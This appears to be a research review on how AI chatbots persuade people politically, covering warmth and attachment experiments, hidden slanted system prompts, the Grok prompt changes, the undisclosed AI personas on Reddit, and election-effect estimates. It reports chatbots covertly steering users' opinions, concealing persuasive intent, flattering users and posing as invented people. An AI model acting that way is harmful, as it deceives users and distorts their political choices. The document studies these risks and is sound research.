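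Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. Some versions were warm, with greetings, praise for the user's questions and emojis. Some explained the arguments through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The plain version, which did neither, was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only references to the participant's background made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive. A version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between versions.

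Praise and emojis from an unfamiliar chatbot are a weak form of warmth. The trial was also too small to measure these effects precisely. According to its power calculation, it could reliably detect an effect of roughly 10 points, so the 7-point losses may be exaggerated or partly due to chance. Still, they are evidence that a warm manner doesn't give a chatbot a large advantage at first meeting.

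Participants who trusted the assistant's competence were more persuaded. Those who trusted it emotionally were less persuaded, once the analysis took their trust in its competence into account. A persona that users find comforting but not especially knowledgeable might therefore have little influence on their politics. (The researchers measured trust after the conversation, so people may have rated the assistant as competent because it had convinced them.)

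Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, studied the effects of similarity between chatbot and user in 1,000 British participants. A version of GPT-5 argued for or against one of five ideas, such as higher taxes on the rich, in either an extroverted or an introverted manner. Participants rated the extroverted chatbot as warmer (3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.0), but the two changed opinions equally. Matching the chatbot's personality to the participant's made no difference to persuasion either.

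Shared opinions had a stronger effect on how people judged the chatbot. People rated a chatbot that agreed with them as warmer, more competent, more trustworthy and more persuasive. But their opinions moved further towards the chatbot's when it disagreed with them.

Some of that difference may be an artefact. A person who already supports higher taxes has less room to become more supportive, although only 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale. As in the election experiments, extreme ratings may also have become milder on their own, which would look like persuasion if the chatbot argued for the opposite side. Even so, users' impressions of a chatbot's persuasiveness are evidently a poor guide to its effect on them.

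These results suggest a difficulty in steering people through a friendly persona. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which training models to give warm replies also made them more sycophantic, or more likely to agree with the user. Agreeing with users wins their trust but doesn't change their views. An operator could have the persona agree with a user for months and then disagree on one chosen issue, but neither experiment tested this.

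### What changes with repeated contact

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the user, and a third's had no personal information.

Participants felt closer to the chatbot each day, rated it as more competent and became more willing to follow its advice. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points over the five days, on a scale where the average was about 4.2, and neither memory nor the profile changed the rate. In the first session, the two groups with personalised chatbots were less willing to take advice than the third group. The memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on at that point, so its instructions to personalise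 may have caused the reluctance.

This pattern is consistent with attachment slowly increasing influence, but closeness may not have caused the greater willingness to take advice. Both may have risen because people got used to the chatbot or found the later topics easier to discuss. The study also cannot show whether closeness made people more gullible. Participants took only one test of whether they accepted impossible suggestions, at the end, and all three groups it compared had grown closer to their chatbots.

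The rise in closeness also seems to conflict with the four-week trial, in which people felt less understood each week. The studies used different questions and subjects, which may explain the difference. Closeness might also rise for a few days and then decline, and the trial could have missed the rise because Kirk and colleagues first measured attachment at the end of the first week.

After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Those whose chatbot was not profile-based had also become less comfortable asking other people. If this happened with political questions, users would hear fewer opinions that might correct a chatbot's slant. But the trial covered only relationship advice and had no group without a chatbot.

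A good track record might make people trust a persona more. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about science, logic and probability. Participants discussed five questions in turn with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group.

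When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed helpful chatbots 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, a chatbot's track record made no significant difference. A chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right.

Trust in these experiments started high and fell only when people saw mistakes. If the same is true in politics, a long friendship with a chatbot has less room to increase trust. But users can rarely check the answers to political questions. Someone who follows a bad recipe finds out the same evening, but may never find out whether a chatbot was wrong about the effects of a minimum wage. Jones and colleagues did not test whether trust earned on one subject transfers to another, as an operator would need it to.

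In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the persuaders' tactic most closely associated with success. This does not show that flattery worked, because the persuaders may have flattered people who were already starting to agree. In the flood-barrier trial, a warm manner that included praise reduced persuasion.

### Two explanations that predict different things

The *information hypothesis* is that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many relevant claims quickly. On this view, friendship with a chatbot adds little, because the same facts are about as convincing from a stranger. The strongest support comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where the AI lost its advantage over debaters when the researchers made its replies shorter and slower. The hypothesis also explains why an extroverted manner and personal references did not increase persuasion.

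The hypothesis can be tested on companions that people talk to aloud. At 150 words a minute, the AI's usual reply in those experiments would take about two minutes to speak, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. A voice companion would therefore make fewer claims than a text chatbot in the same time. If the hypothesis is right, the AI's measured advantage should disappear against a human who speaks at the same speed.

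The *attachment hypothesis* is that a persona gains influence over weeks or months, as trust makes each argument more convincing and attention brings people back to hear more of them. The creator experiment is compatible with this, as are the five-day rise in advice-taking and the greater wish for future companionship among people who had warm chatbots. The experiments that found no benefit from warmth or a matching personality lasted one session, too short for any of this to happen.

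The attention part is compatible with the information hypothesis. Someone who talks to a persona for ten minutes every weekday spends more than three hours a month with it, which is enough time to hear many facts. Attachment could therefore have a political effect without making any argument more persuasive. The two hypotheses conflict only over trust. The information hypothesis predicts that a familiar persona will be no more convincing than an unfamiliar one that uses the same words, while the other predicts that the familiar persona will be more convincing.

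### A trial that could decide between them

The prediction about voice needs only a single-session experiment that compares spoken and written replies. The question about trust needs a longer trial, with time for a relationship to form before politics comes up. It could have three groups:

| Group | First eight weeks | Political conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and warm | Everyday tasks with one moderately warm persona that remembers the user | With the same persona |
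| Familiar and cool | Everyday tasks with one businesslike persona that remembers the user | With the same persona |
| Unfamiliar and warm | Everyday tasks with a new warm persona each week, without memory | With another new warm persona |

The third group would be as used to chatbots and to warmth as the others, but would have no long history with any one persona. Giving this group a new persona every week would avoid the distress of suddenly losing a familiar one. The political phase should be short, because Hwang and colleagues found that people began to treat a new chatbot like their old one within three weeks.

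In weeks nine and ten, participants would ask about one policy issue in four conversations. The researchers would randomly choose whether the answers leaned for or against the policy. They would measure persuasion as movement towards the assigned side, so that the effects of news events and drifting ratings cancel out. All groups would receive the same claims in replies of the same length. Otherwise, a warm persona might persuade less simply because its jokes left less room for facts.

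The main outcome would be support for the policy on a 0 to 100 scale, measured one week after the last political conversation and again six months later. Participants should also make a choice with money at stake, because chatbots that change people's opinions do not always change their actions. Hackenburg and colleagues let people direct £0.25 to the organisation behind a petition, to the charity evaluator GiveWell or to neither. In this study, participants could divide a small sum between groups on opposite sides of the issue. The researchers would measure attachment at the end of week eight, before any political conversation, so that agreement with the chatbot could not inflate it.

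How many people the trial needs depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose an unfamiliar persona shifts opinions by 10 points and a familiar one by 13. That 3-point gain is a little more than an operator might get from a better prompt, since LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* puts the gain from certain prompts at 27%. The results of Yazan and colleagues imply that changes in confidence had an SD of about 24 points. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs:

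*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 24² ÷ 3² ≈ 1,000 people

A trial with three groups would need 3,000 people to finish, so about 4,000 would have to start if a quarter drop out. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.30 SD, or about 7 points here. A trial of that size would probably miss a 3-point effect. Detecting a 1.5-point gain would take four times as many people as detecting a 3-point gain.

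The attachment hypothesis would gain support if only the familiar warm persona were more persuasive than the unfamiliar one. If the familiar cool persona did as well as the warm one, the likelier explanation would be its record of useful help, since people would have felt less affection for it. Equal results in all three groups would favour the information hypothesis. The familiar warm persona might even do worst, just as the influencers in Kim and York's study lost loyal followers by turning to politics.

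To test attention as well, the researchers could stop paying participants after the first opinion survey but leave the slanted chatbots available for another month. They would record how often each group came back, then measure opinions again. They should compare whole groups, because people who choose to return may already agree with the chatbot. If the groups were level at the first survey but the familiar warm group had moved further a month later, attachment would have worked by keeping people talking.

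Such a trial would deliberately encourage attachment and then use it to try to change participants' views. The researchers would need to choose issues that no one is about to vote on, tell participants at the start that the chatbot may try to influence them, and give everyone the opposing arguments at the end. The warning could reduce the effect they want to measure, but without it they would be using attachment to influence 4,000 people without their knowledge.

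## Steering by slanted answers: who can do it and what it does to users

Researchers who slant a chatbot for an experiment usually explain what they did when it ends. An operator engaged in engineered steering does not. Three conditions together separate this practice from other slants:

1. *Intent.* The operator chooses a setting because it expects the setting to move users' political views or behaviour.
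2. *Direction.* The setting tilts answers towards one political side, compared with the answers the same chatbot would otherwise give.
3. *Concealment.* The operator does not tell users about the setting in a place where they would see it while using the chatbot.

An operator can try to steer people and fail, so an effect on opinion is a separate question and not part of the definition.

Many political questions have no agreed neutral answer, so the direction of a slant has to be judged against what the model would otherwise say. Suppose a model would normally give three arguments for a higher minimum wage and one against, and its operator adds an instruction that produces two of each. The instruction moves the answers to the right, although many readers would find the result fairer. This is steering if the operator hides the instruction and hopes that a proposed increase fails, but not if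 the operator wants balance and says so, as Anthropic does about Claude.

### Hard cases

A party that runs a chatbot under its own name to deliberately steer users toward its side is persuading them openly. But the name only identifies the owner, and users can still be misled about what the chatbot is doing. For example, a party could put its logo on a "neutral voter guide" and instruct the guide to describe the other parties by their least popular policies. Users would know who ran the guide but wrongly believe it was neutral.

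A model can lean politically because of its training data, without anyone intending it. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with about 2.5 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues and found that their biases were very similar on most issues. On a subset of 20 issues, the models' responses were closer to the views of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. Rival companies are unlikely to have independently chosen the same slant on so many issues, so shared causes such as overlapping training data are a better explanation.

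The case is harder to judge when an operator has measured the slant and could reduce it, but doesn't. Leaving it because a fix would cost too much is negligent, while keeping it because it might help a favoured party is a political choice, which meets the first condition.

A companion app might agree with every user, praising a socialist's views on rent control and a conservative's views on immigration. If its operator only wants people to keep talking, this is a personalised slant but not engineered steering, because the operator has no political aim and the slants point in opposite directions.

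Flattery may do little to change opinions. Eder and colleagues found that people moved further when a chatbot disagreed with them, and Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found the same among 83 people preparing for an online discussion. But *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which used conversations with 336 people, found signs that those with more extreme views became more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. The flattering companion would become a means of steering if its operator secretly used it to encourage only one party's supporters to vote.

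A state that requires a slant by law is also an operator, because it helps decide how the chatbot behaves. The company may comply only to stay in business. Lawyers and researchers can read the law, but a user who asks about a banned protest may see no sign in the reply that anything is missing. The third condition therefore concerns what users see while using the chatbot, and publishing a system prompt that hardly any user reads does not end the concealment.

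### Where a slant can enter

Different people control different parts of a chatbot, and few of them can see all of it.

| Point of entry | What someone can change there | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The texts a model learns from and the answers that trainers reward | The model's developer, or anyone who retrains a freely available model | The developer's staff. Outsiders see the answers and any published principles |
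| System prompt | Standing instructions about tone, emphasis and subjects | The company that runs the app, which may not be the developer | That company's staff, and the public if the company publishes it |
| Search sources | The websites a chatbot may use and the order of results | The company that runs the app or its search supplier | Users see the pages cited but not the ones left out |
| Memory | The facts a chatbot keeps about a user and how it applies them | Mostly the company that runs the app | Users may see the stored facts but not how they alter an answer |
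| Third-party persona | A character's history, opinions and manner | The character's author, within the platform's limits | The author and often the platform. Users may see only a short description |

The system prompt is the easiest of these to change, but its effect can wear off as a conversation goes on. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites evidence that a chatbot drifts noticeably from its assigned persona within about eight turns, so an operator may have to repeat the instruction.

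Whoever controls a chatbot's search sources can slant its answers even if the model itself is balanced. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) used a left-wing and a right-wing fact-checking chatbot, each limited to its own set of websites. Their accuracy depended partly on those websites. Most participants recognised the chatbots' politics, and 89% of liberals chose the left-wing one while 64% of conservatives chose the right-wing one. People who use a general assistant don't make this choice. Its operator could remove one side's publications from the search results without telling users, and every citation in the answer could still be genuine.

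Third-party personas divide responsibility for slanted answers. A hobbyist might write a character, a platform host it, and another company supply the model. If the character starts to praise one political party, the platform may not know whether the hobbyist's script or the model is the cause.

A slant mostly takes the form of emphasis or omission, wherever it is introduced. The minimum-wage reply that leads with job losses uses emphasis. Omission can mean leaving out the studies that found no job losses, or declining to answer. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research finding that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian that it answered in English. Omission is especially hard for users to notice because they cannot look up a study they have never heard of, as they could a doubtful statistic.

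### Experiments with unannounced slants

In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested a writing assistant rather than a chatbot. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that used GPT-3, an early language model, to suggest how their sentences might continue. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

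Both the posts and the writers' opinions followed the assistant's slant. In a later survey, 45% of people who wrote with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the negative one. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

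A model can shift opinions, even by accident, by producing some views more often than others. Jakesch and colleagues call this *latent persuasion*. Convenience may explain part of the effect, since people in a hurry can accept a suggestion they don't believe. But even participants who spent four to six minutes on their posts wrote more in line with the assistant's views.

The same group later tested other issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that biased suggestions moved participants' views by almost half a point on a five-point scale, in two experiments with more than 2,500 participants. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted, so reading them may be enough. About three-quarters of participants with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

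In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans to chat with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, without mentioning that it might be biased. They created the slant by adding hidden text before each message, such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" (Petrova, 2025, *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political*). Participants sent at least three messages per task and five on average.

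In the first task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They mostly used the chatbot to look things up. About 81% of first messages asked what the subject was, and around 6% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion. This makes the experiment a better guide to everyday use than the ones in which a chatbot openly argued for a side.

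The slanted chatbots still changed people's opinions. On subjects that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift to the right, compared with those who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot had about 2.2 times the odds of a larger shift to the left. On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot had a stronger effect on both parties, but the liberal one moved people no further than the neutral one did. The neutral chatbot itself shifted both parties to the left on these subjects, so the liberal one added little.

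In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget between four services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The table shows the average change in budget share, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot had politics opposite to their own. Changes in bold differed significantly from those of people with the neutral chatbot.

| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
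|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | **−5.7** | −2.7 | +3.0 | **+5.5** |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | **+5.0** | +3.4 | **−6.6** | −1.8 |

These are fairly large changes for a short conversation, but the money was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by changing how they divided it. Many also wanted advice, since nearly half asked the chatbot what it thought of their budget.

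The slanted chatbots relied mainly on emphasis in how they framed the budget. The conservative one wrote more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the three versions in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or repetition. Someone looking for pushy or manipulative language would therefore have found about as much in the neutral chatbot as in the slanted ones.

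### Who noticed

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of people who used a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was biased. Nearly half missed the slant, even though the chatbot's instructions were extreme. The views of those who noticed the slant shifted about as much as the views of those who did not.

This result seems to conflict with *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, which found that people discount a chatbot they think is partisan. The timing may explain the difference, since Fisher and colleagues asked about bias only after both tasks, and some participants may not have considered it until then. The groups were also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. A warning before the conversation might still help.

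Knowledge of AI may offer some protection. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people moved less on the conservative subjects. For the budget, the differences were only marginal. People rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highly may differ in other ways, such as education or confidence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) provides better evidence, because it randomly assigned people to see a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views. The warning helped. (A later section compares different kinds of disclosure.)

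An operator can also tell a chatbot to hide its purpose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots promoted sponsored products, and participants later tried to identify them. About 18% of the products they named were sponsored, and this fell to 9.5% when the chatbot was told to conceal its persuasive intent. People may be more suspicious about politics than about shopping, but Fisher and colleagues did not tell their chatbots to be subtle, so their 54% may be higher than a careful operator would face.

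### When slanted text spreads

A slanted assistant can influence people who never use it if its users post what it writes. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this in two stages in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They first gave nine language models human-written text on 13 contested topics and told them to draft or improve social media posts from it while preserving the author's meaning. Automatic classifiers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

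The models nevertheless shifted opinions, generally in the same direction across companies. Their edits tended to favour gun control and disfavour atheism, for example. The main analysis included only posts that stayed on the author's side of the issue, so an author might well have accepted these edits.

This slant was probably unintended, but an operator could introduce one deliberately. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the system prompt, the edits changed in predictable ways. The slant in favour of abortion weakened, and in some cases reversed, as the added viewpoint became more conservative.

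The second stage used a mathematical model of how people influence one another. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion seen from others

The number λ measures stubbornness. People see each other's real opinions without AI, but with AI an opinion *x* appears to others as *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, where ν is the opinion the AI pulls every text towards and a lower *m* means a stronger pull. The effect is the same as giving everyone an extra acquaintance whose opinion is always ν.

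The *one-off shift* is the average change from editing everyone's starting opinion once. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the lasting change in average opinion equals the one-off shift multiplied by:

(1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)]

Suppose average support for a policy is 0.45, the AI pulls towards 0.70, and *m* is 0.8. The one-off shift is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.45) = 0.05. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.6, and average support settles at about 0.53. If people are less stubborn and λ is 0.1, the multiplier is about 3.2 and support settles at about 0.61. The shift grows because people respond to slanted posts and then write new posts, which the AI slants again.

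Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using Google's Gemma 3 model to edit their posts. In the most favourable conditions, the lasting shift in average opinion on abortion was 8.9 times the one-off shift.

That figure comes from a simulation, and several of its assumptions make the shift larger. The simulated AI users accept every edit, whereas about a quarter of the people with an assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment accepted none of its suggestions. The simulation also runs for 100 rounds with no news events or opposing campaigns. It gives good reason to expect that slanted text can also affect people who don't use the assistant, but the size of that effect is unknown.

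### Chinese content rules

Experiments show that a hidden slant can influence users' views. There is much less evidence that real operators have used one. The clearest example of a deliberate slant is public. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They also prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity.

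The text of the rules shows that the steering is intended and in which direction. It is less clear whether the steering is concealed. Many users presumably know that the state restricts political speech, but the rules do not require a chatbot to tell them what it has left out of a particular answer. The rules are not evidence that the steering changes opinions. Any such effect would be hard to measure because people in mainland China also read news and social media under similar restrictions.

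### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers questions publicly on his social network X. In February 2025 it briefly censored sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On 14 May its replies in unrelated conversations began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the killing of white farmers. xAI blamed an unauthorised change in both cases, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes.

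In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that the May change to Grok's prompt "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies. Whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's system prompts. It did not disclose exactly what had changed or who was responsible, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports.

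The May episode shows that somebody deliberately gave Grok a political instruction without telling users, but not that xAI's management wanted this or what the person hoped to achieve. No one measured an effect on opinion, and a chatbot that raises South Africa in unrelated conversations is more likely to puzzle people than to persuade them. But making the change did not require control of the company or retraining the model. A subtler instruction, used only when someone asked about South Africa, might have stayed in place for much longer.

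xAI's decision to publish its prompts made a later test possible. In 2026, Tsirtsis and colleagues examined X's "Explain this post" button, which asks Grok for background on a user's post. They ran the published prompt on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, five times each, and had another model classify the 1,170 claims that Grok produced.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the author's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the author's side and 4% opposed it. To find the cause, the researchers removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. When they removed the instruction to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for bold and unapologetic), the slant was no longer statistically significant.

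The comparison used the same posts with and without the line, so it is good evidence that the line caused most of the slant. The posts date from 2016, however, and cover a single issue. Intent is also unproven, because the guideline does not mention abortion and its author may not have foreseen the effect. X had published the prompt, but someone who pressed the button would not have seen it. The researchers did not test whether the explanations changed anyone's opinion. (A later section covers audits of Grok and GPT models during the 2026 midterms.)

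### The undisclosed personas on Reddit

The best evidence of an effect on opinion comes from the Reddit case. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider.

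The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. For some posts, a language model inferred the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. Models then wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose one, and an account posted it after a random delay. A researcher checked every comment before it was posted.

As in the British experiments, personal information added little. Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, and replies written from the post alone won one 17% of the time. Replies from a third version, trained on comments that had previously won deltas, won one 9% of the time, compared with 3% for humans.

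404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found that, of the 1,532 comments the forum's moderators released, about 43% claimed a personal identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. According to the draft, no user said they suspected that an AI had written the comments.

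The university's ethics committee had recommended that the researchers inform participants as far as possible and comply with Reddit's rules, Swissinfo reports. They did not follow this advice, and the principal investigator later received a formal warning, according to Retraction Watch. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and eventually decided not to publish the results.

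Concealment was therefore complete, and the researchers clearly intended to change minds, but they had no political side. The AI argued against whatever view each person had posted, whether left-wing or right-wing. A university spokeswoman told the Washington Post that the wider project was about whether AI could reduce polarisation (Ho, 2025). The case fails the second condition, although an operator could meet it by replying only to posts from one side.

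The deltas are evidence that the comments changed opinions, but they probably exaggerate how well the method would work elsewhere. People on this forum ask others to persuade them, and they can award a delta even if their view changes only slightly. The analysis also covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts that received AI comments, because it left out posts that later disappeared. If annoyed users were more likely to delete their posts, the success rate would look too high.

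The invented life stories also make the case a poor guide to chatbots. Someone may reconsider a view on sexual violence because a survivor seems to be describing what happened to her. A chatbot that users know to be a machine lacks that authority, so an operator would have to rely on the information it supplies and whatever trust users have in its persona.

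## From shifts in opinion to shifts in elections

Researchers running a persuasion experiment arrange for everyone in the treatment group to talk to the chatbot, but most voters in an election never talk to one. Suppose a chatbot moves each person it talks to by 4 points and an advert moves each viewer by 1 point, roughly the ratio that Bailey and Torres give for the pro-Harris chatbot and traditional political adverts. If 8% of voters talk to the chatbot and 80% see the advert, the chatbot moves the average voter by 0.32 points and the advert by 0.8, more than twice as much.

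Getting from an experiment to an election result takes four quantities:

1. *Exposure* is the share of voters who consult the steered chatbot about something that bears on their vote.
2. *Switching* is the share of those voters who change sides as a result.
3. *Persistence* is the share of switches that last until the person votes.
4. *Cancellation* is the share of the remaining switches that rival sources undo.

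In a two-candidate race, the margin (the gap between the candidates' shares of the vote) then changes by:

2 × exposure × switching × persistence × (1 − cancellation)

The 2 appears because a voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Persistence and cancellation overlap somewhat, since participants have heard from other sources by the time they take follow-up surveys. Those surveys don't capture the effect of a deliberate response, such as a rival campaign answering the chatbot's arguments.

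### The 2025 framework

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* takes its main idea from the political scientist John Zaller, who observed that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Most research on AI persuasion had measured only acceptance. The researchers ran two experiments on acceptance and then tried to find out how much it costs to expose voters to a message.

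The first experiment had 5,198 American participants and concerned college fees for illegal immigrants. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described excellent students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human participant.

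Three minutes is long for a political advert, so the second experiment used adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants, a newer model and three issues, including a conservative position on the minimum wage. The chatbot again had no advantage over the adverts. Both raised the share of people who agreed by almost exactly the same amount, and the adverts did slightly better on the full five-point scale.

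To estimate the cost of exposure, the researchers ran adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. About $200 bought 55 conversations. Offering people $1 made each conversation cheaper, and recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, was cheaper still. The researchers then divided the cost of each conversation by its assumed long-term effect.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
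|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper, but only because of how the researchers treated the adverts. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advert's effect in a survey experiment would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used 1% for the adverts, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects, and did not discount the chatbot at all. At 14%, an advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot kept only 14% of its effect too, it would cost roughly $340 to $530. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that a campaign would have saved money by switching to chatbots. (A "persuaded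 voter" here is also someone who changed their mind about a policy, and changing a vote is probably harder.)

Chatbots were also difficult to scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, enough for an estimated 5,500 persuaded voters. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advert, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. YouTube, by contrast, estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people. The researchers concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods. The version that the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published reached the same conclusion, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

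### What later work changed

The framework's results on acceptance are now out of date. The newer chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested did persuade more people than a campaign advert. They shifted opinion on the same immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, up from about 13 for the older chatbot. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the lowest estimate of a chatbot's cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48 to about $31. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of human persuaders.

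Exposure has changed less for campaigns that have to find their own audience. A growing number of them use AI to text voters, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported just before the 2026 midterms. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election that April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. Of the more than 1.1 million people texted, just over 10,000, or about 1%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Even if a tenth of those who replied had switched to Taylor, her margin would have grown by only about 2,000 votes, in a race she won easily.

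Companies that sell the technology are more optimistic. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at one of them, Vector Political, says 5% to 10% of people reply. The company sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is again about one conversation per hundred texts. Both figures could be right if the company texted each person several times.

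The operator of a general-purpose assistant does not have this difficulty, because its users come to it for other reasons. The framework cites an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Someone who gained control of one of them would pay almost nothing for exposure and would be limited mainly by how often users ask about politics. The framework's cost estimates are therefore a poor guide to engineered steering. Chen and colleagues worry in particular about malicious actors taking over a system that people already rely on for political information.

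### A worked example

Imagine a two-candidate election with a million voters. Suppose 8% of them consult the same steered chatbot, 4% of those switch to the candidate it favours, and a third of the switches last. Then 80,000 people consult it, 3,200 switch and about 1,070 still vote differently on the day. The margin moves by about 2,130 votes:

2 × 0.08 × 0.04 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0021, or 0.21 percentage points

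If 40% consult the chatbot, the margin moves by about 1.07 points. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the example sets cancellation at zero.

The 8% comes from the Pew Research Center, which got the same figure in mid-October 2026 as earlier in the year (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Using it here assumes that everyone who asks about the election asks the same chatbot. The figure also includes people who only wanted to know where to vote. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that about 40% of these users sought suggestions on how to choose a candidate. If only they were exposed, the margin would move by less than 0.09 points. Only 4% of adults 50 and over used chatbots for election information, compared with 11% of younger adults, so exposure would be just under 7% in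 an electorate where 60% of voters are 50 or over.

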